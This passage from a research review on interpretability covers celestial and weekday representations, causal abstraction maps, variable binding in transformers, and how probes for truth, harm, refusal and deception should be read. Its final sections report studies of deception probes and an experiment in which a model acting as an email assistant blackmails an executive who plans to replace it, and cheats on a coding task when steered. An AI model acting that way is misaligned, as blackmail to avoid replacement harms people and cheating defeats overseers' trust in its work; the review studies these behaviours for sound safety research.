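The two sets of coordinates are strongly related. For points spread evenly over the sky, the correlation is 0.995 between δ and sin δ and about −0.75 between α and *y*. A probe for the sphere could therefore score fairly well on a flat map.

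The maps differ where right ascension jumps from 360° back to 0°. Two stars on the celestial equator at 10° and 350° are 20° apart in the sky but 340° apart on the flat map. To test which map the models used, Berdnikov and Liokumovich measured the squared distance between every pair of objects in the eight leading principal components and fitted it as a weighted sum of the squared differences in *x*, *y*, *z*, α and δ. If the models used the flat map, α would need a positive weight. Its weight was zero or negative, while *y* and *z* together had a clearly positive weight.

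They couldn't divide the remaining weight between δ and sin δ, because the two are almost identical. This matters little, since each declination has exactly one sine, so choosing between them is just a relabelling. They also checked for a three-dimensional map that included the stars' distances from Earth, but found only weak correlations that varied from model to model. An object's distance from the centre of the fitted sphere depended more on whether it was a star or a constellation than on its distance from Earth.

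The shape is a sphere, at least in those components, but whether it encodes position in the sky is less certain. All the main prompts were about what lies near an object, and the sphere almost vanished from the leading components when the prompts were about properties such as age or temperature. The models might instead be representing which objects texts describe as neighbours, which mostly matches where the objects are.

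The reasoning models' answers add to the doubt, because they probably don't come from the sphere. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, the exception among the seven, shows little sign of the sphere. Yet when the researchers asked it for coordinates and let it reason, it placed over 70% of the objects within 1° of their true positions. The other reasoning models' answers were also far more accurate than their spheres. Berdnikov and Liokumovich didn't intervene on the sphere, and they leave its role open. By Shea's standard, we can't yet say what the sphere represents, because nobody knows what it does for the model.

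### When every algorithm fits every network

Even a successful intervention proves little if researchers have too much freedom in choosing what to intervene on. In causal abstraction, that freedom lies in the alignment map, which translates activations into the variables of a small algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map at each layer can be any one-to-one function, a perfect map exists for every algorithm that solves the task. They assume that:

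- the possible inputs can be listed, as texts can;
- different inputs never produce the same activation at any layer;
- at every layer, some activation leads to each possible output;
- the network is large enough to hold the algorithm's steps in order;
- the network solves the task.

The weekday questions show how such a map can work. Suppose each of the 49 questions produces its own activation at some layer, and the map sends each activation to a pair, the starting day and the number of days. To replace Friday with Monday in "three days after Friday", we change the pair from (Friday, 3) to (Monday, 3) and run the map backwards. This gives the activation from "three days after Monday", and the network answers Thursday. The swap works even if no part of the layer represents the starting day, and it would also work for other variables that together identify the question, so the test shows only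 that the network answers the questions correctly.

Sutter and colleagues found that flexible maps can succeed in practice too. They tested Pythia language models on sentences that mention two people. In one, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, so the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm had one inner variable, the order in which the two names appear. With a flexible nonlinear map, interchange interventions succeeded 100% of the time, even in untrained models with random weights. But on a separate task about whether pairs of objects match, flexible maps did very well for two algorithms and stayed near 50% for a third.

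This is much like Newman's objection that a claim about structure is empty if any relation can satisfy it. Similarly, a claim about a network's causal structure is empty if any map is allowed. Geiger and colleagues compare the theorem to older arguments by Hilary Putnam and John Searle that almost any physical system implements almost any computation.

### Which maps to allow

The obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps, which can rotate the activation space but not bend it. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the largest that Sutter and colleagues tested, linear maps became more successful during training roughly as the model learned the task, while flexible maps were nearly perfect from the start. Linear maps are therefore much better at detecting whether the model has learned anything, although they too sometimes scored higher than the model itself. Sutter and colleagues recommend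 them only where there is reason to expect linear features, and admit that they can't formally justify their own leaning towards linearity.

A rule that variables must be encoded linearly is partly justified, because a layer can directly read a variable that has its own flat subspace. But a network may need several steps to extract a variable, as Llama seems to when it turns the name of a month into a number, and a strict linearity rule would miss variables like that.

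Testing on new inputs is a better safeguard, and it works for any kind of map. When Sutter and colleagues tested a flexible map on sentences with names that weren't in its training data, it failed. Like grue, the property it picked out matched the order of the names only when the names were familiar. Geiger and colleagues also put most weight on generalisation. They accept that even a contrived map gives researchers some control over the network, but expect only variables native to how the network works to predict its behaviour in new cases.

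*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) adds three precautions. Each variable should have a separate part of the network, the test should penalise maps that ignore real causal influences, and researchers should intervene on several variables at once. According to the paper, these precautions reduce the problem but don't remove it.

These results suggest choosing a simple class of maps in advance and testing the fitted map on values or tasks that were not used to fit it. The month result meets this standard fairly well, because Feucht and colleagues used a linear subspace and could move sums between tasks.

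### Units and facts

None of these restrictions separates the count from its logarithm. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, explain why. They divide a representation into blocks, one for each concept, and ask which changes of coordinates preserve every causal abstraction built on those blocks. Any one-to-one change within a block does, as does any reshuffling that keeps track of which coordinates belong to which concept. Any other change that mixes blocks breaks at least one abstraction, though it may preserve others.

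Suppose that Claude has one block for the character count and another for the line width. Replacing the count with its logarithm changes only the count's block, because setting the count to 42 is equivalent to setting the logarithm to 3.74, whatever the width. Replacing the count with the number of characters left mixes the two blocks. A count of 42 leaves 8 characters on a line of 50 and 18 on a line of 60, so setting the count to 42 no longer determines a single value of the new variable.

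Researchers could test which variable the block encodes by copying it from a line of width 60 that has reached 52 characters into the aluminum example, which has reached 42 out of 50. Both lines have 8 characters left, so nothing should change if the block encodes characters left. If it encodes the count, the model should behave as if the line were already too long and break it even before a short word like "tin".

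Whether the curve encodes the count or the characters left is therefore a question of fact, while choosing between the count and its logarithm is a choice of units, like Celsius or Fahrenheit. Some units are still better than others. If we scrambled the labels for the counts, the rule for breaking a line would become a huge table, although it would predict the same breaks. Whether later layers treat the step from 40 to 45 like the step from 45 to 50 is also a question of fact, but we can state the answer using either the count or its logarithm.

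## Whether a learned curve works as a variable that can be bound

A curve can encode a definite variable, such as the character count, without providing a place that can hold any value, as *x* does in a program. The program can copy the value of *x* into *y*, and the instruction "add one to *x*" works the same way whatever *x* holds. So far, this report has used a weaker definition of a variable, which requires only a range of mutually exclusive values. Variable binding means attaching a value to a place like *x*, or to an owner.

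Suppose a text mentions a meeting on Monday and a flight on Wednesday. The weekday ring can represent either day, but that doesn't show that a language model can use it for both days and keep track of which day goes with which event.

### Two days on one ring

On the heptagon, Monday is (1, 0) and Wednesday is about (−0.22, 0.97). Their sum, (0.78, 0.97), points in exactly the same direction as the Tuesday vector and is 1.25 times as long. If a network stored Monday and Wednesday by adding their vectors in this plane, the result would look like a slightly strong Tuesday.

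If each day had its own perpendicular direction, the sum would show that Monday and Wednesday are both present, but not which is the day of the meeting, because addition ignores order. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) gives the example of a duck and a capybara. The sum of their vectors is the same whether the duck is perched on the capybara or the capybara is perched on the duck. Binding is therefore a problem for discrete features as well as for curves.

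### The dispute over symbols

Fodor and Pylyshyn gave the classic statement of the problem in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They argued that thought needs representations built from parts, and operations that respond to how the parts fit together. For example, a symbolic machine can have a rule that takes any expression of the form "P and Q" and writes down P. The rule works for expressions the machine has never met, because each one contains P as a part. A simple network might instead link a node for "A and B" to a node for "A". It would need a separate link from "C and D" to "C", because the nodes for "A and B" and "C and D" have no parts.

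They also considered replacing sentences with lists of features. "John loves Mary" becomes John-as-subject, loves and Mary-as-object. If Bill also hates Sally, the list grows to six features, but the same six would also describe John loving Sally and Bill hating Mary. More specific features, such as being the one who loves Mary, would remove the ambiguity, but a network would then need about as many features as there are sentences. Replacing the features with points on curves would not help, because the list would still leave out which subject, verb and object belong together.

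Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could implement a symbolic machine, but objected that it would then be only a way of building one, not a rival theory of thought. *Systematicity redux* presents this as a dilemma about systematicity, the fact that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. If networks can't explain systematicity, they fail as a theory of thought, and if they explain it by implementing a language of thought, they offer no alternative to one. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, place Gary Marcus's *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) among works that take a similar position.

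Chater and Oaksford (1990) replied in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture* that connectionists had often proposed structured representations, so the main disagreement could not be about whether structure exists. Paul Smolensky made the best-known of these proposals.

### Tensor products and their cost

In *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, Smolensky (1990) represents each role and each value as a vector. To bind a value to a role, the network multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other, which produces a table. It then adds the tables for all the role-value pairs.

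Let the role vector for the meeting be (1, 0) and the one for the flight (0, 1). The combined table is

| Role coordinate | First day coordinate | Second day coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 |
| Second | −0.22 | 0.97 |

Multiplying the table by the meeting's role vector gives (1, 0), which is Monday, and multiplying it by the flight's role vector gives Wednesday. If the two events swap days, the rows swap, so the network can distinguish the two cases.

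The role vectors don't have to be perpendicular, but if they aren't, the network must read the table with different vectors. Suppose the flight's role vector is (0.6, 0.8). Reading with the meeting's role vector gives Monday plus 0.6 of Wednesday, or (0.87, 0.58), which is closer to Tuesday than to Monday. Reading with (1, −0.75) cancels Wednesday and returns Monday exactly. The network can recover each day this way as long as no role vector is a linear combination of the others.

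In most such tables, no single entry represents only Monday. Fodor and Pylyshyn required a symbol's parts to be physically present and to cause the system's behavior. A network can recover the parts from a tensor product when they are needed. Whether this counts as having parts or as a substitute for them depends on how literally one takes the requirement.

Binding a value to a role this way multiplies their dimensions. A day with two coordinates and a role with two need four dimensions, the same as two separate rings. Ten events with independent roles need 20. Binding one full activation of 4,096 numbers to another would take a table of nearly 17 million, which does not fit back into an activation. If the value is itself a table, as a meeting with a day and a place might be, binding it to a further role multiplies the size again.

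Tony Plate's holographic reduced representations (1995) avoid this growth by compressing the table. As Wattenberg and Viégas explain, the method uses circular convolution, which projects an *n* by *n* table down to *n* numbers but allows only approximate recovery. It adds the entries along the table's diagonals, which wrap around at the edges. On the heptagon, the approximation is too poor to be useful. If the meeting and the flight are both on Monday, both rows of the table are (1, 0), and the diagonals sum to (1, 1). Reading out either event then gives a point closest to Tuesday. With long, random-looking vectors, such errors tend to average out.

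### Slots in an activation

A third method suits transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, better than tensor products do. Instead of multiplying two vectors, the network transforms each one with its own matrix and adds the results:

*r* = *Ax* + *By*.

If *A* and *B* are random rotations in a high-dimensional space, they send the same day to two nearly perpendicular directions, so each matrix acts as a slot. Wattenberg and Viégas point out that attention heads do something similar when they copy information from other tokens, although the heads' matrices need not be random or close to perpendicular. The slots interfere more as their number grows.

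An SAE trained on activations with two slots would probably find each feature twice, once for each matrix, and so overcount them. Wattenberg and Viégas call the duplicates echo features. For weekdays, the SAE might return fourteen features, or a researcher might find two rings, although the model has only one kind of value in two roles. A probe trained on the meeting's slot would not read the day in the flight's slot.

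Feucht and colleagues found separate subspaces in Llama 3.1 8B for the starting month and the number of months. These look something like slots, but they serve a particular task. A program can create a new variable whenever it needs one, and separate subspaces alone don't show that the model can do this.

Evidence that trained networks use tensor products is mixed. Wattenberg and Viégas cite a largely negative study of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, and some positive signs in recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time.

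### Tags on separate tokens

A transformer can also keep the two days in separate vectors, because the activation at "Monday" remains available after the model has read "Wednesday". The model gains new activations with each token and applies the same weights to all of them, which weakens Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument that a network can't gain memory without changing its connections.

The model still has to find the right token. *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) gave an early explanation of how this works in Meta's LLaMA models and in Pythia, a family of open research models. Given a text in which Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, the larger models add one tag to the activations for Alice and France and another to those for Bob and Thailand. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country with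 Bob's tag.

They tested this in LLaMA 30B by estimating the difference between the two tags and using it to swap them. Accuracy, measured against the original text, was at least 99% before any swap. It fell to 3% or less when they swapped the tags on either the countries or the people alone. Swapping both sets restored it to at least 97%, as expected if only matching matters. Random vectors of the same length had no effect.

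These tags work because each pair keeps its own tokens. If the model added both pairs into one activation, the sum would contain Monday, Wednesday and both tags, but would not indicate which tag belonged to which day. Adding a tag therefore can't replace a tensor product when several pairs share an activation.

The tags were also continuous. Many combinations of known tags worked as tags, including ones Feng and Steinhardt had never observed in the model. When two tags were close together, the model confused the pairs and guessed between them. So a continuous code can do the binding, whatever kind of value it binds.

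The same tags also work for different kinds of value. Feng and Steinhardt used tags from questions about coloured shapes in the capitals task with three people. The model answered correctly 71% of the time, compared with 88% with the task's own tags and about a third by guessing. The tags largely transferred even though colours lie on a curved surface in at least one later Llama model and countries have no obvious scale.

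### Where the tags blur

Later studies found that the mechanism depends heavily on order. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) identified a subspace that mainly encodes whether an item came first, second or third, and showed that changing this encoding changes the binding. A model could then answer a question about Bob by finding Bob's place in the list and retrieving whatever else has the same place.

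Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested this explanation on longer lists. Their first prompt reads, in effect, "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?" In the second prompt, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie and Pete loves jam, and the question is about Ann. They copied the activation at the last token of the second prompt into the first. The model's answer then depends on what that activation contained:

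| Content of the copied activation | Answer to the first prompt |
|---|---|
| the second place in the list | jam |
| the name Ann | ale |
| a pointer to the word "pie" | pie |

All three mechanisms appeared in nine models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. In lists of 20 groups, position was the main mechanism at the beginning and end. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the answers in Gemma 2 2B, and many other answers came from neighbouring groups. The model relied more on the name or the pointer there.

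Gur-Arieh and colleagues checked the account by building a small formula that combines a bell curve around the right position with sharp peaks for the other two mechanisms. Its predictions had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's probabilities, where 1 is a perfect match. A version that used only the exact position scored 0.44, worse than treating every item as equally likely.

A memory address in a computer works as well for the tenth item as for the first, and doesn't depend on what is stored there. Binding in these models works for arbitrary pairs, which a list of fixed associations could not handle. But it is less reliable at some positions than others, and it depends partly on the words being bound. With 10,000 tokens of filler between the items, information about position almost vanished for the first half of the list, except for the first item.

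### A network that follows names

Wu and colleagues came closer to the programmer's sense of a variable by training a transformer on programs. Each program has 17 lines, such as *b* = 8, *q* = *b* and *z* = *q*, and the last line is a query for the value of one letter. To find *z*, the model has to follow the chain back to 8 and ignore the other chains. The network had 12 layers and no built-in memory for variables.

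At first the model guessed digits at random and was right 12% of the time. It then learned to choose the digit on the first or second line. This raised its accuracy to 56% because long chains usually start near the top. It learned to follow the chains only much later, and then answered over 99.9% of new programs correctly. It kept the shortcut for the first line but added a more general method that overrides the shortcut when necessary.

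Wu and colleagues changed the starting digit and copied activations between runs to trace how the value moved from line to line across layers 6 to 9. One attention head handled both the second and the third step of a chain, so the network reuses at least some of its components. They also found separate subspaces for the digit and the letter at the same token. Swapping only the digit's subspace changed the answer as predicted 92% of the time, and swapping only the letter's did so 87% of the time.

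This network can attach any of ten digits to any of 26 letters and copy the digit along a chain. Nobody built a symbolic memory into it, so the result counts against the claim that a network needs special machinery for variables. This holds even if, as Marcus could reply, the network has learned to implement such a memory. Wu and colleagues do describe its activations as addressable memory. The result is weaker evidence that the network can bind *any* value, because the test programs used the same letters and digits as the training programs.

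The digits in this task are only labels, since the network never has to add or compare them. In the researchers' plots, they form separate clusters rather than a curve. The network therefore doesn't need a continuous code to have bindable variables.

### How general the addition is

Llama 3.1 8B uses the same addition mechanism for calendar questions and plain sums. This looks like another part of the symbolic idea, an operation that works regardless of its inputs.

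Addition is a weak test of binding, though. "Six months after August" and "eight months after June" both give 14, so the model can add the two numbers without tracking which was the starting month. This may be why Feucht and colleagues had much less success separating the two inputs for plain sums. They could swap the starting month correctly in 93% of cases and the number of months in 98%, but the figures for plain sums were only 62% and 64%, even with about twice as many dimensions. "Six months before August" would be a better test, because order matters in subtraction, but they studied only questions about later dates.

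The model's trouble with answers that wrap around the year also suggests a limit. A general procedure for remainders would convert 14 to 2 whether the subject was months or bare numbers. Feucht and colleagues asked the model for the remainder of *a* + *b* after division by *k*, with *k* from 2 to 100. It did badly for most values of *k*, including 7, 12 and 24. Even when the sums were no larger than those in the calendar and clock questions, it did worse than on those questions. So its way of getting from 14 to February seems specific to months, rather than a general operation that takes 12 as an input.

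Fodor and Pylyshyn would not accept errors alone as proof that a system lacks a general rule. People also make mistakes in long sums and do better with pencil and paper, which suggests that they know the rule but run short of memory or attention. Feucht and colleagues tested a small model from 2024 without letting it write out its steps, so their results don't establish the limits of what language models can calculate.

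### A curve without binding, and binding without a curve

Whether a representation is continuous is independent of whether it can be bound as a variable. Claude 3.5 Haiku uses a finely graded code for the number of characters in the current line, but there is only one current line, so the model doesn't need to record which line the count belongs to. Wu and colleagues' network, by contrast, represents digits discretely and can bind them to any letter.

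Claude has separate curves for the character count and the line's width. These resemble two slots for the same kind of value, but they don't show that the model could create a third slot for a new quantity.

Learned curves therefore give neither side of the old dispute much support by themselves. They show how a network can represent a value and its relations to other values, but Fodor and Pylyshyn were asking how it keeps track of which value belongs to which object. Tags, pointers and separate tokens provide better evidence on that question, and they work in much the same way for values that have no curve.

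A more direct experiment would combine the two lines of research. Researchers could give a model a text in which the soup is at 62° and the tea at 71°, check that the model represents both temperatures on the same curve, and then swap the tags. If the model now gave 71° for the soup, they could move the activation for that temperature a short way along the curve and ask for both temperatures again. If the temperature is a bound, continuous variable, the model's answer for the soup should change by a matching amount and its answer for the tea should stay the same.

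## What follows for reading truth, harm and deception inside models

It is easy to check whether a model has the right weekday or character count. Safety researchers want to read less clear-cut properties from activations, such as whether a model takes a statement to be true or recognises a request as harmful. They usually train a probe on examples with and without the concept. The training labels are only yes or no, but the probe returns a number. The meaning of that number depends on whether the concept is simply present or absent, or has values in between.

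### Three readings of one score

Suppose a probe for harmful requests returns 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score could measure how harmful the request is, in this case much worse than a petty offence but short of the worst. It could express 70% confidence that the request is harmful at all. Or it could measure how strongly the concept of harm is active in the model, which may be high just because the text is about harm, as in a history of poisoning.

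How harmful a request is often doesn't match how confident we can be that it is harmful. A request for help dodging a train fare is certainly harmful, but only slightly, whereas a vague question about nerve agents could lead to disaster even though it is probably innocent.

Suppose a chatbot's operator runs the probe on the question "Which cleaning products are dangerous to mix?" and gets 0.7. If the score is a degree of harm, the operator might answer fully below 0.3, leave out practical details from 0.3 to 0.8, and refuse above that. If the score is the model's confidence *p* that the request is harmful, the threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. When answering a harmful request is nine times as bad as refusing a harmless one, refusing is better whenever 9*p* > 1 − *p*, or *p* > 0.1. If the score is a level of activity, the operator has to know how harmless questions on the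 same subject score. If 99% of them score below 0.9, for example, a threshold of 0.9 would flag the other 1%.

| Reading | Threshold for refusing | Action at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Degree of harm | 0.8 | answer without practical details |
| Confidence | 0.1 | refuse |
| Activity | 0.9 | answer fully |

Researchers haven't agreed on what a feature's strength means. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) notes that people usually read the strength of an SAE entry as intensity, but that nobody understands it well. *Neural Networks Use Distance Metrics* (2024) finds no widely accepted definition of an intensity feature. In *The Signs Were Always There* (2026), keeping only the plus and minus signs of a model's final activation preserved 56% to 94% of its next-token accuracy. The paper concludes that sign encodes content and magnitude encodes confidence, but the experiment supports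 the first claim better than the second.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, point out that many probes measure distance from a decision boundary, and that rescaling this distance to between 0 and 1 doesn't make it a probability. A score of 0.5 might mean that the model is uncertain, or only that the probe can't classify the statement.

### Truth

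Marks and Tegmark (2023) concluded in *The Geometry of Truth* that large enough language models represent the truth of statements linearly. Many probes accordingly place true and false at opposite ends of one direction.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested this on 16 open models by adding a third class, statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." Two-class probes often confidently labelled these statements true or false. The best directions for detecting truth and falsehood were not exact opposites, as they would be if the invented statements lay halfway between true and false. Their effective rank was 1.93, where 1 would mean a single line and 2 would mean two fully independent directions. "Neither" therefore looks like a separate signal rather than a middle value, although the probe may partly be detecting unfamiliar names. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad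 agree that their invented statements need further validation.

The truth direction also changes with depth. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) reports results for probes trained on Llama 3.1 8B with sentences like "The city of Paris is in France." From layer 4, the probes were nearly perfect on such sentences, but in layers 4 to 10 they got negated sentences almost exactly backwards. A probe that only detected whether the city and country belong together would make the same mistake. The problem disappeared in the middle layers. For arithmetic, a usable truth direction appeared only later in the network.

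*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) compared five kinds of truth in Llama 3.3 70B: definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on one kind worked well on the others. It almost completely failed on sycophantic lies, in which the model drops its earlier answer to agree with the user, with an AUC of about 0.55 (guessing gives 0.5). A probe trained on everything together did well on all of them, so a general direction exists alongside narrower ones. But steering along the narrow directions made the model more confident in correct answers, while steering along the general one slightly reduced its performance, so the best direction for detecting truth may not be one that the model uses.

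These results favour several dimensions over one, but don't show whether truth comes in degrees. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, studied degrees of belief in 12 models. They calibrated a three-way probe and counted a statement as believed if "true" was its most likely class. Their threshold was the lowest probability of "true" among these statements. They then placed each believed statement *P* after other statements *x* that the model did not reject, in the form "Given *x*, *P*", and measured how often the probability of *P* stayed above the threshold.

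A belief's probability explained less than half of the variation in this stability. For example, a model might give "Oslo is in Norway" the same probability as "Paris is in France", but also find "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible. When Dies and colleagues matched beliefs for probability and challenged the models in conversation, the less stable beliefs shifted more in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject. The differences of degree therefore help predict behaviour. But the probe was trained on three classes, so its degrees may reflect how easily it separates them rather than a graded variable in the model.

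### Refusal and harm

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found one direction that controls refusal in each of 13 open chat models. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, then found whole cones of such directions, with up to five dimensions, in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. A cone contains every sum

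λ₁*b*₁ + λ₂*b*₂ + … + λₙ*b*ₙ

in which the *b*s are perpendicular directions and no λ is negative.

All the directions in a refusal cone have the same effect, unlike those in the weekday ring, which each stand for a different day. Refusal can therefore take up several dimensions without being a variable with several values. Its strength may still matter. But Wollschläger and colleagues defined the directions so that adding more of one steadily raises the probability of refusal, and trained them to do this, so the rise is not independent evidence that refusal is graded.

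A model can refuse a request without representing it as harmful. *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* reports a test that followed a harmless request with the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" Steering along a harm direction tended to change the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction mostly left it at "No", even though the refusal direction makes models decline ordinary requests. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of only 0.16 between the two directions in OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS. A probe trained on refusals may therefore miss harm that the model represents.

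Harm may have several dimensions, because its direction varies more across risk categories than the refusal direction does. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) trained probes for 55 kinds of harm and found them accurate. But training 55 probes would produce 55 directions even if the model did not represent 55 separate kinds of harm.

None of these studies tests whether the activations represent *how* harmful a request is. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) acknowledges that its harm probes predict only yes or no, and that real use may need finer risk scores. The harm probes in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful, which is some evidence for the activity reading.

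### Deception

Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, trained probes to tell deceptive arguments from honest ones in models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The best probes were over 90% accurate. The researchers then repeatedly removed the direction a probe had found and trained another probe on what was left, finding 20 directions that encode deception in Qwen 3B and nearly 100 in Qwen 14B. This could mean that deception has that many aspects, that the model stores one distinction redundantly, or that deceptive arguments differ from honest ones in many small ways.

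*AgentDecept* (2026) shows how much a deception probe's detection rate can depend on its threshold. It fed transcripts of Gemini agents to another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed that model's activations for signs that an agent had falsified something. The AUROC was 0.979, but with the threshold set to raise a false alarm on 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught only 56.8% of the deceptive transcripts, and at 1% it caught 18.9%. Because the probe read a different model from the one that wrote the transcripts, the result shows that a model can recognise falsification in a text, but not that a deceptive model represents its own deception.

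### Character traits

To find a trait such as extraversion, researchers often subtract a model's average activation without the trait from its average with it. The difference is called a persona vector, and adding more of it produces more of the trait only within limits. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) steered models towards either end of the Big Five personality traits, but the models' answers turned to gibberish beyond a strength of 0.4. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), most traits became stronger at low steering strengths and weaker at high ones, while coherence fell throughout.

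*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) used a language model to score traits from 0 to 100. It classed a trait as steerable if its average score started below 70 and steering raised it by at least 10 points. A trait that is either present or absent in each answer can have the same average as one that varies by degree. An average of 50 could come from answers that all show the trait moderately, or from an equal mix of answers that show it fully and answers that don't show it at all.

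Steering halfway along a persona vector need not produce half the trait, and traits can respond differently even within one model. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) steered five traits. The effects on autonomy and deference grew smoothly until the output collapsed. For eagerness to use tools, intermediate strengths made the model perform worse, and only high strengths produced a stable new behaviour. For persistence and risk calibration, steering suppressed the model's habit of asking the user questions without producing a new behaviour in its place.

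### Emotions

The most detailed study of emotions is Anthropic's *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions. They computed a vector for each emotion by averaging its activations and subtracting the average over all emotions. The first principal component of these vectors had a correlation of 0.81 with human ratings of how pleasant the emotions are (valence), and the second had a correlation of 0.66 with ratings of how intense they are (arousal). Together the two components accounted for only 41% of the variance, so the vectors also contain much besides valence and arousal.

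Sofroniew and colleagues also tested degrees directly by giving Claude messages that differed only in a number, such as how much of the painkiller Tylenol the user had taken. In the late layers, the reading for "terrified" was higher at 8,000 mg than at 1,000 mg, while the early layers showed no clear difference. So the model was responding to what the dose meant and not just to the digits. But a larger dose is both more dangerous and more certain to be dangerous, so the test doesn't separate degree from confidence.

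Steering with these vectors changed how often the model misbehaved. In one scenario, an early version of the model acted as an email assistant and could blackmail the executive who was about to replace it. It did so in 22% of runs without steering, 72% with a small amount of the "desperate" vector added, and none with the same amount subtracted. With the "angry" vector, blackmail peaked at a low strength and then declined. At high strength, the model revealed the executive's secret to the whole company, so it had nothing left to use as blackmail. More of an emotion can mean less of a particular behaviour, so a threshold on the emotion would be a poor substitute for a threshold on the behaviour.

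Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, treat valence and arousal as continuous variables and emotion names as labels. In Llama 3.1 8B, they fitted two axes to vectors for 27 emotions. The fit was very close, but a close fit is easy to get with so few points. In a better test, using 44,728 words that people had rated, positions along the axes correlated with the ratings at 0.71 for valence but only 0.23 for arousal.

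Sun and colleagues then steered the model in 12 directions at 45 strengths. The valence of its writing changed steadily, by up to about 0.75 points either way on a five-point scale. Lowering arousal also raised refusals on one benchmark from 20% to 86%. They suggest that steering makes words such as "sorry" more likely because of those words' emotional tone. If so, the refusals need not reflect any judgement about harm.

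*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) objects that the representations in Anthropic's study are consistent and discrete, while the brain activity behind a human emotion varies. This counts against comparing the vectors to human emotions, but not against using them to predict what a model will do.

### The case for each reading

A yes-or-no reading suits yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to block a message. It is also easy to audit, because an auditor can count missed cases and false alarms. However, someone has to choose a threshold, and it will work on new data only if the same score means the same thing there. For the harm probes that flagged harmless prompts, a threshold set on one dataset did not transfer to another. A high AUROC does not rule out this problem, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, which in Stevens's terms means treating them as an ordinal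 scale. Squaring every score, for example, would turn 0.7 into 0.49 but leave the AUROC unchanged.

A graded reading keeps information that a threshold discards. With a threshold of 0.5, scores of 0.51 and 0.99 lead to the same action. Knowing the degree would let an operator match the response to the severity, and might also allow steering with fewer side effects. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), emotions lie along a curve, so a straight path from joy to anger may cross a region that the model's activations rarely occupy, which could cause side effects. The paper proposes going through neutral instead.

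These advantages depend on real intermediate cases producing the intermediate values, and on those values having intermediate effects. Llama's weekday ring failed both requirements. For valence, steering provides some evidence of intermediate effects. For harm and deception, the usual two-class training sets can't show whether either requirement holds.

### Testing the values in between

A better test would have people rate requests on the same topic at five levels of harm, then train a probe on only the lowest and highest levels. If the activations represent harm by degree, the probe's scores for the middle levels should fall between the extremes in the right order. If they represent harm as either present or absent, the score for each request should be close to one extreme or the other. Researchers should check this before converting the scores to a 0-to-1 scale, because the conversion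 can itself push them towards the ends.

To separate the three readings, researchers could change one thing at a time:

- the severity of the harm, with the user's intention equally clear;
- the clarity of the intention, with the possible harm unchanged;
- the number of references to harm in a text that remains harmless.

If the score rises in all three cases, it mixes degree, confidence and activity, and no single threshold will suit it.

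Calibration also depends on the reading. If a score of 0.7 is confidence, about 70% of the requests that receive it should be harmful. If it is a degree, those requests should have an average harm rating about 70% of the way up the scale. Researchers should check this on intermediate cases kept out of training, since a probe that is right about obvious requests can still be wrong about borderline ones. They should also check each dataset separately, as *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) does for probes on Llama 3.3 70B. If 50% of the requests scoring 0.7 are harmful in one dataset and 90% are in another with the same number of such requests, the combined figure is 70%, and the probe wrongly appears calibrated.

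Researchers could set an activation to an intermediate value, early enough for later layers to process it, and ask the model how harmful the request is. This is better than counting refusals, because models represent harm and refusal separately. Researchers should look at individual answers as well as the average, because a graded representation should produce moderate ratings, while a present-or-absent one should produce a mixture of high and low ratings. Sofroniew and colleagues saw something like the graded pattern when they steered Claude away from "calm": signs of agitation, such as capital letters, increased with steering strength. But when they steered it towards "desperate", it cheated more often on a coding task without any visible sign of desperation, so the wording of an answer won't always reveal the activation that produced it.
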